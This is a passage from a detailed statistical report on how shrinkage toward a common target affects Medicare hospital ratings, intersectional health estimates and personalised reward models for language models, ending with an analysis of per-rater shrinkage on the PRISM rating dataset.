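It carries over easily to raters. In the example of 100 raters, the shrunk estimates average 1.0, while the group's own ratings average about 2.0. With a standard error of 0.14, the discrepancy would be easy to see. But someone has to think of the group and know who belongs to it.

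### A target that depends on volume

George and colleagues repaired the model by replacing the common mean of the hospital effects with

γ_0 + γ_1·log(volume + 1).

A small hospital's estimate still moves most of the way to its target, but the target is now the typical result for hospitals of its size. The estimate of γ_1 was −0.106, with a 95% interval from −0.116 to −0.096, so each doubling of volume lowers the target odds of death by about 7%. The old model is the special case in which γ_1 is zero, which the fitting procedure could have returned. The new model made the held-out outcomes e^27.5, or about 900 billion, times more probable than the old model did.

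More elaborate versions let the variance depend on volume and added the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed and whether the hospital could perform certain heart procedures. Of 4,396 hospitals, the Hospital Compare model put only 30 in the high-mortality category, and none of those were among the 1,116 with the lowest volumes. The most elaborate model put 1,028 there, including 906 of the 1,116.

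These results don't contradict Stein's theorem. James and Stein proved it for measurements with equal variances and a particular formula for the weight given to each group's own data. But hospitals differ enormously in size, and the random-effects model shrinks the smallest ones most. George and colleagues warn that shrinkage isn't always safe and can be very harmful when the target is badly chosen.

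The repair underrates excellent small hospitals, because they have too few patients to prove their quality and their estimates move toward the poor results of their peers. Similarly, moving the target to the mean of the 100 raters removes the group's bias of 1.0, but the estimate for a member whose preference matches the general population's would then be 1.0 too high on average.

Silber anticipates this objection from Medicare. He answers that the existing model gives small hospitals average estimates however good or bad they are, and that the new target is less biased on average. That is a good answer for a patient choosing a hospital, but it is less satisfying for an excellent small hospital, which is now pooled with weaker performers, as Clemente was. George and colleagues suggest publishing the uncertainty with each estimate and looking for characteristics that distinguish the better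 small hospitals from the others.

Silber would use volume to calculate the predicted death rate but not the expected rate CMS compares it to. If the expected rate also depended on volume, CMS would be comparing small hospitals with other small hospitals, and most of their excess deaths would disappear from the published ratio.

### What Medicare does now

A committee of statisticians reviewed CMS's methods, and its white paper, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2011), recommended considering shrinkage targets that depend on hospital characteristics. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) notes that the white paper cited the work of Silber and coauthors. Yet Silber wrote in 2019 that CMS's model had not changed appreciably in a decade.

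The heart-attack measure has changed since, but apparently without giving small hospitals a different target. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary of the rule issued on July 31, 2026, lists two modifications. CMS is adding patients from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries, and shortening the measurement period from three years to two. FAH (2026), a federation of hospitals, opposed the changes and also mentioned a move to a newer system of diagnosis codes for adjusting patient risk. The Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*, which lists the main changes to Medicare's hospital reporting programme from 2005 to 2027, does not mention a volume-based target for any year. These documents are summaries and could omit a technical change, but omitting a new target would be surprising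 because it would probably reclassify hundreds of hospitals.

The additional patients will weaken the shrinkage slightly. If Medicare Advantage doubles the number of patients per year and the period is a third shorter, each hospital has about a third more patients in total. That would raise a small hospital's own-data weight of 0.05 to roughly 0.07. CMS also still uses the general approach for other outcomes. The Quality Reporting Center (2026) describes a measure of severe obstetric complications that adjusts for 34 conditions present on admission and includes a random effect for each hospital.

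### Small strata in health research

Shrinkage has a good record with small groups in research on health inequalities. Researchers in this field often want estimates for people who share several characteristics, such as older Hispanic women with low incomes, because the effects of sex, ethnicity and income may not add up. The groups in this intersectional research, called strata, quickly become small. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) simulated 33,000 people and divided them by sex, ethnicity, education, income and age into 384 strata, some with fewer than ten people.

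The tutorial's method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), gives each stratum a random effect, as the Hospital Compare model does for each hospital, so it shrinks the estimates for the smallest strata most. In the tutorial's data, the strata's average values of HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar, ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 before shrinkage and from 34.2 to 48.1 after. Evans and colleagues say the method handles small strata better than some alternatives but doesn't entirely avoid the problem of small numbers.

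In *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022) compared MAIHDA with six other methods that allow for such combinations. They simulated populations with 192 strata and a health condition that affected about 3% or 15% of people, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. They knew the true rate in every stratum, so they could measure the average error directly, and they counted every stratum equally, regardless of size.

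In the smallest samples, of 2,000 people, a stratum had about ten members on average and often no cases. MAIHDA was the most accurate of the seven methods in the smaller samples. Calculating each stratum's rate separately, which corresponds to no pooling, was among the least accurate, along with random forests and a regression containing every possible interaction. But MAIHDA was no better than an ordinary main-effects regression, which adds up the separate effects of each characteristic and ignores combinations. In large samples, MAIHDA and most of the other methods were more accurate than that regression. An average over 192 strata can hide large errors in a few of them.

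MAIHDA avoids the hospital error mainly because of what it shrinks estimates toward. Besides the random effect for each stratum, the model contains a fixed effect for each characteristic, so the estimate for older Hispanic women with low incomes moves toward what their age, ethnicity, sex and income separately predict, rather than toward the average person. Shrinkage reduces only the part specific to the combination. With very little data, MAIHDA's estimates therefore end up close to the predictions of main-effects regression, which also explains why the two methods tied. The repaired hospital model works the same way, with volume as the characteristic.

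The simulations were also an easier case than the hospital data, because small strata had no consistent tendency to be worse off. Mahendran and colleagues drew new effects for each run, and a characteristic could either raise or lower the risk. Small hospitals did tend to be worse off, and the Hospital Compare model left out the characteristic that would have revealed this.

MAIHDA also differs from the example of 100 raters in that it pools the data of everyone in a stratum before shrinking, so the weight on a stratum's own data rises with its number of members. Suppose an analyst pooled the raters' data by group in the same way, and group means differed from their targets with a variance of only 0.1. The group's own mean, with a sampling variance of 0.02, would get a weight of 0.1/0.12, or 0.83, instead of the 0.5 that each person's data gets separately. The bias in the group's estimate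 would fall from 1.0 to 0.33 even if the target stayed at the population mean.

With real data, the choice of method can greatly change the estimates for particular groups. Mahendran and colleagues also estimated rates of high blood pressure among 9,576 Americans in 60 strata. For Black men aged 60 and over with incomes above the poverty line, main-effects regression gave 76.5% and MAIHDA gave 65.3%. For Hispanic women of the same age with incomes below the line, the figures were 50.5% and 60.3%. The true rates are unknown, so we can't tell from these differences which method was more accurate.

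For reward models, the danger depends on which characteristics accompany a shared deviation. Raj found that six demographic characteristics explained little about PRISM raters, which suggests that demographic groups there shared only small deviations, at least in how they used the rating scale. This doesn't rule out groups whose members share a taste that nobody recorded. The closest parallel to the hospitals would be a link between preferences and the number of ratings. For example, people who dislike a chatbot's usual style might soon stop using it and so leave few ratings. Shrinkage would then move their estimates toward the preferences of the people who stayed.

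## Where does shrinkage enter a reward model, and when does it change which answer wins?

Medicare's model uses an explicit prior to shrink hospital effects. Reward models contain similar shrinkage in several places, but developers usually call it something else, such as regularisation or a choice of starting weights.

People use a reward model mainly to choose between answers, so an error matters most when it changes which answer scores higher. That depends on the sign of the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), which is positive for a rater who prefers A and negative for one who prefers B. Shrinking the gap toward zero weakens the preference but leaves the same answer ahead. If the gap instead shrinks toward that of a majority who prefer the other answer, its sign can change, and the model then gives a higher score to the answer the rater likes less.

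### One reward for everybody

Ordinary reward modelling shrinks individual estimates the most, because it pools all raters completely. Even a rater who supplies a thousand comparisons gets the same estimate as everybody else.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% prefer A with a probability of only 0.1. (The smaller group would have a support rate of 20% in *PAFO* (2026), which measures how common a user's preferences are.) By the Bradley–Terry formula, the true gaps are +2.20 and −2.20. Without labels that tell raters apart, the model can fit only the average probability:

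0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) call this average the pooled win probability. A reward that fits it exactly has a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. This pooled reward ranks the answers correctly for the majority, though with a gap about half as large as it should be, and ranks them incorrectly for the minority.

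*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that with two groups, the pooled probability is always further from the smaller group's probability than from the larger group's. Here the pooled probability of 0.74 is 0.64 away from the minority's and 0.16 away from the majority's. The minority's distance grows with the majority's share, reaching 0.76 when the majority is 95% of raters. Collecting more comparisons from the same population makes the estimate of 0.74 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the minority's probability.

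*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of not knowing the rater as a game in which a player picks an answer and then meets a random rater. In this example, a player who always picks A matches the rater's choice 74% of the time, while one who learns who the rater is before choosing can match it 90% of the time.

The pooled gap also differs from the average of the raters' gaps, which is 1.32 here. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference moves the pooled probability little more than a strong one does. Suppose instead that 80% of raters prefer A with a probability of 0.65, a gap of +0.62, and 20% prefer B with a probability of 0.99, a gap of −4.60. The pooled probability is 0.52, so A wins, although the average gap of −0.42 favours B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain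 in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that pooled win probabilities alone can't reliably identify the answer with the highest average reward. Two populations can produce the same probabilities but have different average rewards.

Two common features of training make matters worse for unusual raters. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner. If three random raters vote on each pair in the first example, A wins 83% of the majority votes and the fitted gap rises from 1.05 to 1.60. When a prompt has more than two answers, a pooled reward that can score each answer freely ranks them by Borda score, which is how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike.

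### Pulls toward zero

Weight decay penalizes the square of every weight in the model, which pulls each weight toward zero. The strength of the pull depends on the penalty's multiplier and the amount of data.

The simplest case is a penalty on the rewards themselves, which Halpern and colleagues discuss as part of a method for handling near-duplicate answers. Suppose the penalty adds 0.05 × (r(A)² + r(B)²) to the average loss per comparison. The pooled gap in the first example then falls from 1.05 to 0.84. If a developer fitted a separate reward to one member of the minority, the gap would shrink from −2.20 to −1.54. A stronger penalty would shrink both gaps further, but neither would change sign, because the penalty is flat at a gap of zero and only the data determine which direction lowers the loss there.

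A reward-centring penalty is usually (r(A) + r(B))². For a single pair, this fixes only the overall level of reward, which comparisons leave undetermined, so unlike shrinkage it leaves the gap between r(A) and r(B) at 1.05. Raj used a centring penalty to train the PRISM reward model.

With several features, shrinking weights toward zero can still change which answer wins, because some weights may shrink more than others. Suppose a rater has a weight of +1 on detail and −1.5 on jargon, and answer A has one unit more of each than B. A's true score is 0.5 lower than B's, so the rater prefers B. If detail varies in almost every comparison and jargon rarely does, training might recover 90% of the first weight and 40% of the second. The model then scores A higher than B by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so it picks the wrong answer even though both weights have the correct sign. This error is most likely to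 affect raters whose unusual tastes concern features that rarely appear in the data.

When a developer uses low-rank adaptation, as Raj did, weight decay pulls the network's weights toward those of the pretrained model instead of toward zero. This method leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them, so weight decay shrinks only the additions.

### When partial pooling picks the wrong answer

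If the target is the population's preference, the two-level model gives an exact condition for a reversal. Suppose each rating is a noisy measurement of how much more a rater likes A than B. The population's average gap μ is above zero, and this rater's true gap θ is below it. The expected estimate is

ωθ + (1 − ω)μ.

This is negative, and therefore has the right sign, only if ω|θ| > (1 − ω)μ. Dividing by (1 − ω)|θ| gives ω/(1 − ω) > μ/|θ|. Since ω/(1 − ω) equals τ²/V, or nτ²/σ², the condition becomes

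n > (σ²/τ²)(μ/|θ|).

In the earlier examples σ²/τ² was 4, so the prior acts like four extra ratings equal to μ. If μ = 1 and θ = −0.5, the rater needs more than 8 ratings to outweigh the prior, because eight ratings that average −0.5 only cancel four ratings of +1. A rater with θ = −2 needs more than 2 ratings, while one with θ = −0.1 needs more than 40. The prior therefore reverses a mild dissenter's estimated preference more easily than a strong dissenter's.

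Reaching the threshold only makes the right answer as likely as the wrong one, because the ratings are noisy. For the rater with θ = −0.5, taking σ² = 4 and τ² = 1:

| Ratings | Expected estimate | Chance of picking B with partial pooling | Chance with a separate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.50 | 14% | 64% |
| 4 | +0.25 | 31% | 69% |
| 8 | 0.00 | 50% | 76% |
| 16 | −0.20 | 69% | 84% |
| 32 | −0.33 | 86% | 92% |
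| 64 | −0.41 | 96% | 98% |

This rater is 1.5 units from the population mean. With four ratings, partial pooling lowers the rater's mean squared error from 1.00 to 0.81, so the rater gains under the break-even rule for squared error. But the chance of picking the right answer falls from 69% to 31%, because the pooled estimate is more often on the wrong side of zero.

Partial pooling nevertheless picks the right answer most often over the whole population. With the same μ, τ² and σ², 16% of raters in a normal population prefer B. If everyone gives four ratings, the model picks the preferred answer this often:

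| | Raters who prefer A | Raters who prefer B | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 84% | 68% | 82% |
| Partial pooling | 97% | 33% | 87% |
| One pooled estimate | 100% | 0% | 84% |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy, in the last column, would choose partial pooling. It is 5 percentage points more accurate overall than separate estimates, but half as accurate for people who disagree with the majority. Compared with the single pooled reward that most developers use now, it raises accuracy for those people from zero to one third.

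### User embeddings

Some reward models represent each user by an embedding, a list of numbers that the model reads along with the prompt and the answer. The method of Li and colleagues, personalised RLHF (P-RLHF), builds the embedding from two parts:

e_i = e_0 + o_i.

The generic part e_0 is the same for everyone, and o_i is user i's offset from it. An offset of zero gives the user the generic preference. New users without a written profile get e_0 alone, so for them the method is complete pooling.

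Training combines two losses on the same comparisons. One, with weight α, uses each user's own embedding, which is the generic embedding e_0 plus an offset. The other, with weight 1 − α, uses e_0 for everybody. At α = 0 the offsets get no training signal. Above zero, the generic loss still trains e_0 and the shared language model to suit the population, and it leaves less of the total loss to move the offsets from their starting values. Since the generic loss doesn't contain the offsets, α isn't quite a prior on them. Any weight decay on the offsets would pull each user's modeled preference toward the generic one, which for a dissenter means toward the majority.

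With enough data, the offsets can overcome this. Li and colleagues took the ten most prolific workers in a dataset of Reddit summaries and simulated new preferences for them, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. They set α to 0.5 and trained the language model directly, without a separate reward model. The model then wrote longer summaries than before for the seven and nothing for the other three, which is the ideal answer for someone who always prefers the shorter text. With the generic embedding, it wrote long summaries, much as it did after ordinary training. The test was easy because the minority was 30%, the preference was single and simple, there was no noise, and each worker supplied a lot of data.

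Variational preference learning (VPL) makes the prior explicit. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads a few comparisons from one user and returns a normal distribution over a vector z, which represents that user's tastes. A decoder then scores answers given z. The training objective rewards accurate predictions and subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the divergence between the user's distribution and a standard normal prior. For one coordinate of z with mean m and variance s², it equals

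(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)/2.

The m² term is the same squared penalty that a normal prior produces in the two-level model. It pulls each user's mean toward zero, and its multiplier sets how strongly. Zero is the centre of the space of users, not a point of indifference, and the reward there depends on which users the encoder places nearby. If most users share a taste, the model will probably assign a similar taste to a user whose comparisons are uninformative.

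Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users who each gave only a few comparisons. In one dataset, users disagreed because some chose answers for helpfulness and others for honesty. A single reward model built on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted 50% of the choices correctly, while VPL predicted 75%.

However, shrinkage can become total. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that VPL's encoder sometimes returned the same distribution for every user, with a mean near zero and a variance near one. The penalty is then almost zero, and the decoder ignores z, so the method applies a single reward function to everybody. Statisticians call this posterior collapse. In terms of the two-level model, ω is zero even for users who supply plenty of evidence.

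With four types of simulated user, VPL collapsed in all of Kim and Kim's runs, which used two Llama models and three multipliers for the KL term. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a single reward. With two types of user, both models collapsed at the smallest multiplier, 3 × 10⁻⁷, but kept most coordinates of z active when it was ten times larger, so the prior's strength does not explain the collapse by itself. Kim and Kim suggest that VPL also collapses because comparisons of long texts are noisy and hard to compress into one vector, and because the decoder can already predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone.

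Their remedy pairs each user with an imaginary opposite who makes the reverse choice in every comparison. Training pushes the encoder to give the two opposite means and equal variances, which it can't do if it returns the same distribution for everyone. Together with a more flexible distribution for z and a changed decoder, this raised accuracy with four types of user to about 62% and prevented collapse in every run.

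### A few shared features

Another way to save data is to build every rater's reward from the same few ingredients. P-RLHF has a version that does this with embeddings, making each one a weighted mixture of a few cluster centres. Barreto and colleagues apply the idea to the reward itself:

r_h(x, y) = w_h1·φ_1(x, y) + … + w_hd·φ_d(x, y).

The d features φ score an answer y to a prompt x on criteria that the model learns from all raters. Each rater h has a separate set of weights on these features. To adapt the model to a new person, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression on that person's comparisons.

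Here the atypical rater is limited by the span of the features, meaning all the rewards that some choice of weights can produce. If two answers have identical features, every rater's model must give them equal rewards, and so each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever ratings that person gives. Dong and colleagues make the same point about answers that a reward model's internal representation merges. The model cannot learn a preference outside the span even from unlimited ratings, whereas in the two-level model ω approaches one as ratings accumulate and the bias disappears.

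The rater gets the closest reward within the span, which can misrank particular pairs. Suppose someone dislikes flattery, and the features measure friendliness but not flattery. Flattering answers are usually friendly, so the regression gives friendliness a negative weight and ranks a curt answer above a warm, honest one the person would prefer. More comparisons of the same kind would reduce the model's uncertainty about that weight without correcting it.

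The number of features and the choice of training raters determine how tight this restriction is. In their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of user. Their model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices. They also took features from an ordinary pooled reward model and refitted only the final weights for each person. This did no better than using the pooled reward for everyone, which suggests that pooled training had discarded the information that distinguished the users.

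The criteria that the features capture depend on who rated the answers. If only one training rater cares about a criterion, adding a feature for it barely lowers the total loss. Barreto and colleagues prove a related bound on the gap between training error and error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, this bound stays above zero no matter how many examples each rater supplies. For a fixed total number of examples, it is tightest when each example comes from a separately drawn rater. Using a new rater for each example helps the model learn features that cover many tastes, but it leaves almost no data for estimating any one training rater's weights.

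A restricted set of features can also hurt typical raters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and coauthors showing that when a single reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, there are populations in which every rater prefers A to B but the fitted reward ranks B higher. This happens because the same weights have to fit all the other comparisons, which can outweigh the unanimous one.

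### A learned starting point

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum but learn a common starting point, w_0, for every user's weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, treats each user as a small learning task. During training, it starts from w_0, takes one gradient step on some of a user's comparisons and measures the error on the rest. It then adjusts w_0 and the shared base rewards to reduce that error across users. A new user's weights also start at w_0 and move one or a few steps.

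Starting from w_0 and stopping early has much the same effect as a prior centred on w_0. The simplest case is one rater with n ratings and the squared-error loss ½Σ(y_i − w)². One gradient step of size α gives

w = w_0 + αn(ȳ − w_0),

so the own-data weight is αn. After k steps it is 1 − (1 − αn)^k. With four ratings and a step size of 0.02, ω is 0.08 after one step and 0.57 after ten. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, show that the equivalence with a normal prior is exact for linear regression in general. The step size, the number of steps and the data together determine the prior's variance.

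The equivalence is less exact for other models. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) objects to applying the result to a neural network that learns formal languages, because the network doesn't meet the proof's assumptions. Meta Reward Modeling learns from comparisons with a logistic loss, so the formula for ω is only a guide there too.

The condition for a reversal still follows from the gradient. Suppose the starting weights give A a gap of +1 over B, and a new user always chooses B. If the answers differ by one unit on a single base reward, each comparison reduces the gap by 0.73α, where α is the step size and 0.73 is the probability that the starting weights assign to A. With a step size of 0.1, a single gradient step needs at least 14 comparisons to put B ahead. The PRISM users in Cai and colleagues' experiments had about six conversations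 each, half of which were held out for testing. The step size there was 0.001, although its effect depends on how the base rewards are scaled.

Cai and colleagues used two base rewards and found no noticeable gain from more. With two, a user's ranking of answers depends only on the ratio of the two weights and their signs, so the model describes all differences in taste with a single angle. That may be enough for the few preferences we can infer from sparse data, but it can't represent many unusual combinations of tastes.

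For PRISM users who were not in the training data, Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% of choices correctly, a single pooled reward predicted 64.2%, and a version that trained each user's weights independently predicted 63.1%. The differences are small, but the order matches the calculation for raters with four ratings each, where partial pooling came first and separate estimates came last.

The method also gives extra weight during training to users whose choices it predicts badly, which moves w_0 and the base rewards toward them. This can benefit both users with unusual tastes and users who answer inconsistently, since both produce high errors. Removing this extra weight lowered accuracy on the worst-served tenth of new users by only 0.7 percentage points.

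### Offsets and positive scales

Some shrinkage can't change any ranking. Raj's method keeps one pooled reward and gives each rater a scale a and an offset b, so that the predicted score is a·r + b. For two answers,

(a·r(A) + b) − (a·r(B) + b) = a(r(A) − r(B)).

The offset b cancels when two answers are compared, and as long as a is positive, the answer with the higher pooled reward stays ahead. Shrinking b therefore can't change which answer wins, and neither can shrinking a from one positive value to another, however many answers there are. Raj measured the same pair accuracy, 68.34%, with individual calibration and with one common calibration.

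A rater who prefers the opposite order to everyone else needs a negative scale. A separate regression for that rater might find one, but shrinkage toward a positive population average can make it positive. The reversal condition applies here too, with scales in place of gaps. After shrinkage, only one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a negative scale. This kind of calibration can improve the predicted scores without helping a rater whose ranking the pooled reward gets wrong.

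The size of *a* still matters for training a language model, because training depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

### The penalty in policy training

The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far the language model, or policy, can exploit errors in the reward, as Liu and colleagues explain. With this penalty, the usual training objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

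Here π is the policy's distribution over answers and π_ref is the distribution of the reference model, usually the language model before this stage. A larger β means a stronger pull toward the reference. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) If training reaches the best possible policy, that policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. For two answers,

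ln(π(A)/π(B)) = ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

The policy favours B only if the reward gap in B's favour, divided by β, exceeds the reference model's preference for A on this scale. Even if the reward model has correctly learned an unusual preference for B, the reference model acts as a second prior and can still make the policy favour A. Halving a rater's scale a has the same effect on this formula as doubling β, so calibration can change the policy even when it doesn't change the ranking.

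The table shows the probability that the trained policy gives A rather than B. It uses the rewards from the first example, where the pooled gap is +1.05 and the true minority gap is −2.20.

| β | Pooled reward, reference gives A 50% | Pooled reward, reference gives A 90% | Minority rater's own reward, reference gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 94% | 75% |
| 1 | 74% | 96% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 99% | 10% |
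| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

With an even reference and β = 1, the policy reproduces the population's 74% exactly. With a weaker penalty, the minority's preferred answer almost disappears from the policy's output, which researchers call preference collapse. This can happen even when the reward model has estimated the pooled probabilities perfectly. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that policy training can magnify small errors in the reward.

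Collapse to a single answer increases average agreement with raters but reduces agreement with the minority. A policy that always gives A matches a random rater's choice 74% of the time, while one that gives A 74% of the time matches it only 62% of the time. For the minority, the first policy matches 10% of the time and the second 31%.

A weaker penalty (a smaller β) helps an atypical rater when the reward is the rater's own, because that reward can then overcome a reference model that favours the majority's answer. With a pooled reward, a smaller β moves the policy further toward the answer the rater doesn't want.

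## What happened when raters' scores were shrunk on purpose?

Raj's PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage) explicitly applies the two-level model to people who rate AI answers. "Empirical Bayes" means estimating the prior from the raters instead of fixing it in advance. The method shrinks estimates of how each rater uses the rating scale but doesn't change the order of answers, so its results are about how accurately it predicts scores.

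### The PRISM scores

The main test used PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about personal values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers per turn. This produced 68,371 scores, or about 46 per person.

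Participants chose their own topics, so different raters scored different answers. A rater with a low average may be harsh, or may have asked questions that the models answered badly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also warn that slider positions are noisier than rankings and harder to compare between people.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt twice, 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases show that the noise in a person's scores can be large, but not how often it is.

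### Fitting and shrinking the lines

Raj started with a single reward model for everybody, a version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B trained on 26,876 PRISM comparisons. It chose the preferred answer in 64% of comparisons by people outside its training data. For each of the 1,394 raters with at least six scores, Raj then fitted a straight line from the model's score r to the rater's own score:

score = a_j·r + b_j + noise.

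The slope a_j is how many points rater j's score rises when the model's score rises by one unit. The offset b_j is the rater's baseline.

Next, Raj estimated how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters. Finally, Raj moved each rater's slope and offset toward the population values, using separate weights for the two because a rater's data can determine one well and the other badly. The sampling variance of a slope is σ²/(n·Var_j(r)), where Var_j(r) is the variance of the model's scores for the answers that rater rated. If those answers all had similar model scores, the slope shrinks heavily even when the rater gave many ratings. Slopes and offsets were almost uncorrelated across raters (0.09), so Raj could shrink them separately.

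The offsets had a between-rater variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of 10.8 points on the slider. The noise in a single score had a standard deviation of about 23.5 points. The ratio of noise variance to between-rater variance, σ²/τ², is therefore about 4.8, so for offsets the prior has about the same effect as five extra scores at the population's baseline. If a rater's scores average 20 points above what the common line predicts, the shrunk offset is about 10 points above average with 5 scores, 14 points with 10, and 18 points with 46.

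Estimating the variances also adds error, but very little with this many raters. In Raj's simulations, it raised the average squared error of the slopes by about 0.2% with 1,394 raters and 4% with 100.

### How far the error fell

Raj randomly split each rater's scores into five parts and predicted each part using lines fitted to the other four. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in points on the slider.

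| Method | Error | Change from the common line |
|---|---|---|
| No fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One common line | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Shrunk lines | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement came from fitting a separate line to each rater, which lowered the error by 1.79 points. Shrinkage lowered it by another 0.40. A rater with around 46 scores already has a fairly precise line, so shrinkage has little noise to remove. Even the best method misses a typical score by about 23 points, more than twice the standard deviation of the offsets.

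The gain was smaller under stricter tests. It fell from 8.58% to 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines on each person's earlier scores and predicted the later ones, and to 5.88% (95% interval 5.17% to 6.63%) when he held out whole conversations. A random split can put answers from the same conversation in both the fitting and test data, and those answers share a topic and often a model. About a third of the original gain therefore seems to depend on having already seen part of the same conversation. The 5.88% figure is the relevant one for a system that has to predict scores in a new conversation.

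Under this strictest test, P-GenRM, a more resource-intensive method, did better, reducing the error by 8.13%. It groups users around learned prototypes and fits a line for each one. It also uses a different kind of reward model, so the comparison can't show whether prototypes are better shrinkage targets than the population average.

### Offsets and slopes

Most of the gain on PRISM comes from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers. A system that only recorded how generously each person tends to score would therefore achieve most of the improvement without judging the answers.

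A slope is harder to interpret. A nearly flat line may belong to a rater who uses only a small part of the slider, or to one who uses the whole slider but values qualities that the pooled reward model ignores, so that the model's scores barely predict theirs. Shrinkage pulls both slopes toward the population's, which makes the second rater appear to share the majority's taste more than they do. The error figures can't distinguish these two kinds of rater.

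Raj also tested the lines on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gives to the choices people made. The average loss per comparison was 5.7% lower with shrunk lines than with the common line, but the loss on the median comparison hardly changed. Raj attributes the gain to hard-to-predict comparisons by a minority of raters with unusual offsets.

This explanation is incomplete. A rater's offset cancels when the model compares two answers for that rater, so only the slope can change the likelihood. But raters with unusual offsets may also have unusual slopes. People who put nearly everything at the top of the slider have little room to distinguish good answers from better ones, and people who put everything at the bottom have the same problem. Both groups would have flat slopes, and a linear correlation between offset and slope across all raters could miss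 this pattern.

### Who gained and who lost

With no scores from a rater, the shrunk line is the same as the common line. With about three scores, the shrunk line did worse than the common line, and with five or more it did better. Separate lines matched the common line only at 20 scores per rater. Raj recommends using the common line until a rater has given five scores.

In the two-level model, partial pooling has a lower average error than complete pooling for any number of ratings, if the variances are right. Raj attributes the failure at three scores to the trade-off between bias and variance, but under the model that trade-off alone can't make partial pooling worse on average. With so few scores, either the estimated weights must have been too high or the model's assumptions must have failed. For example, slider scores can't go past either end of the scale, so their noise isn't normal.

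Raj reports that shrinkage helped 1,002 of the 1,394 raters (71.9%) and hurt 392 (28.1%), and presents the harm as falling on minority raters. But the caption of the plot behind these numbers defines improvement relative to the common line. Against that baseline, according to the earlier break-even rule, shrinkage should mainly hurt typical raters and help unusual ones.

The right baseline for finding unusual raters whom shrinkage hurts is a separate line for each rater. Shrunk lines had lower error than separate lines for 77.3% of raters and did no better for the other 22.7%. The break-even formulas give a rough idea of which raters should be in each group. The calculation below uses Raj's variances for the offset, ignores slopes, and assumes 37 scores per rater for fitting, which is four fifths of the PRISM average.

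| Baseline | Share that shrinkage didn't help | Share expected to lose | Raters expected to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common line | 28.1% | 25% | Offset within 3.4 points of the average |
| Separate lines | 22.7% | 14% | Offset more than 15.7 points from the average |

The observed shares are somewhat higher than expected. Chance probably explains part of this, because each rater's result depends on a limited number of noisy scores, so some people who should have gained will appear to have lost. The formulas also assume that every rater has the same number of scores, whereas the real numbers ran from 6 to 144. Results varied most among the raters with the fewest scores.

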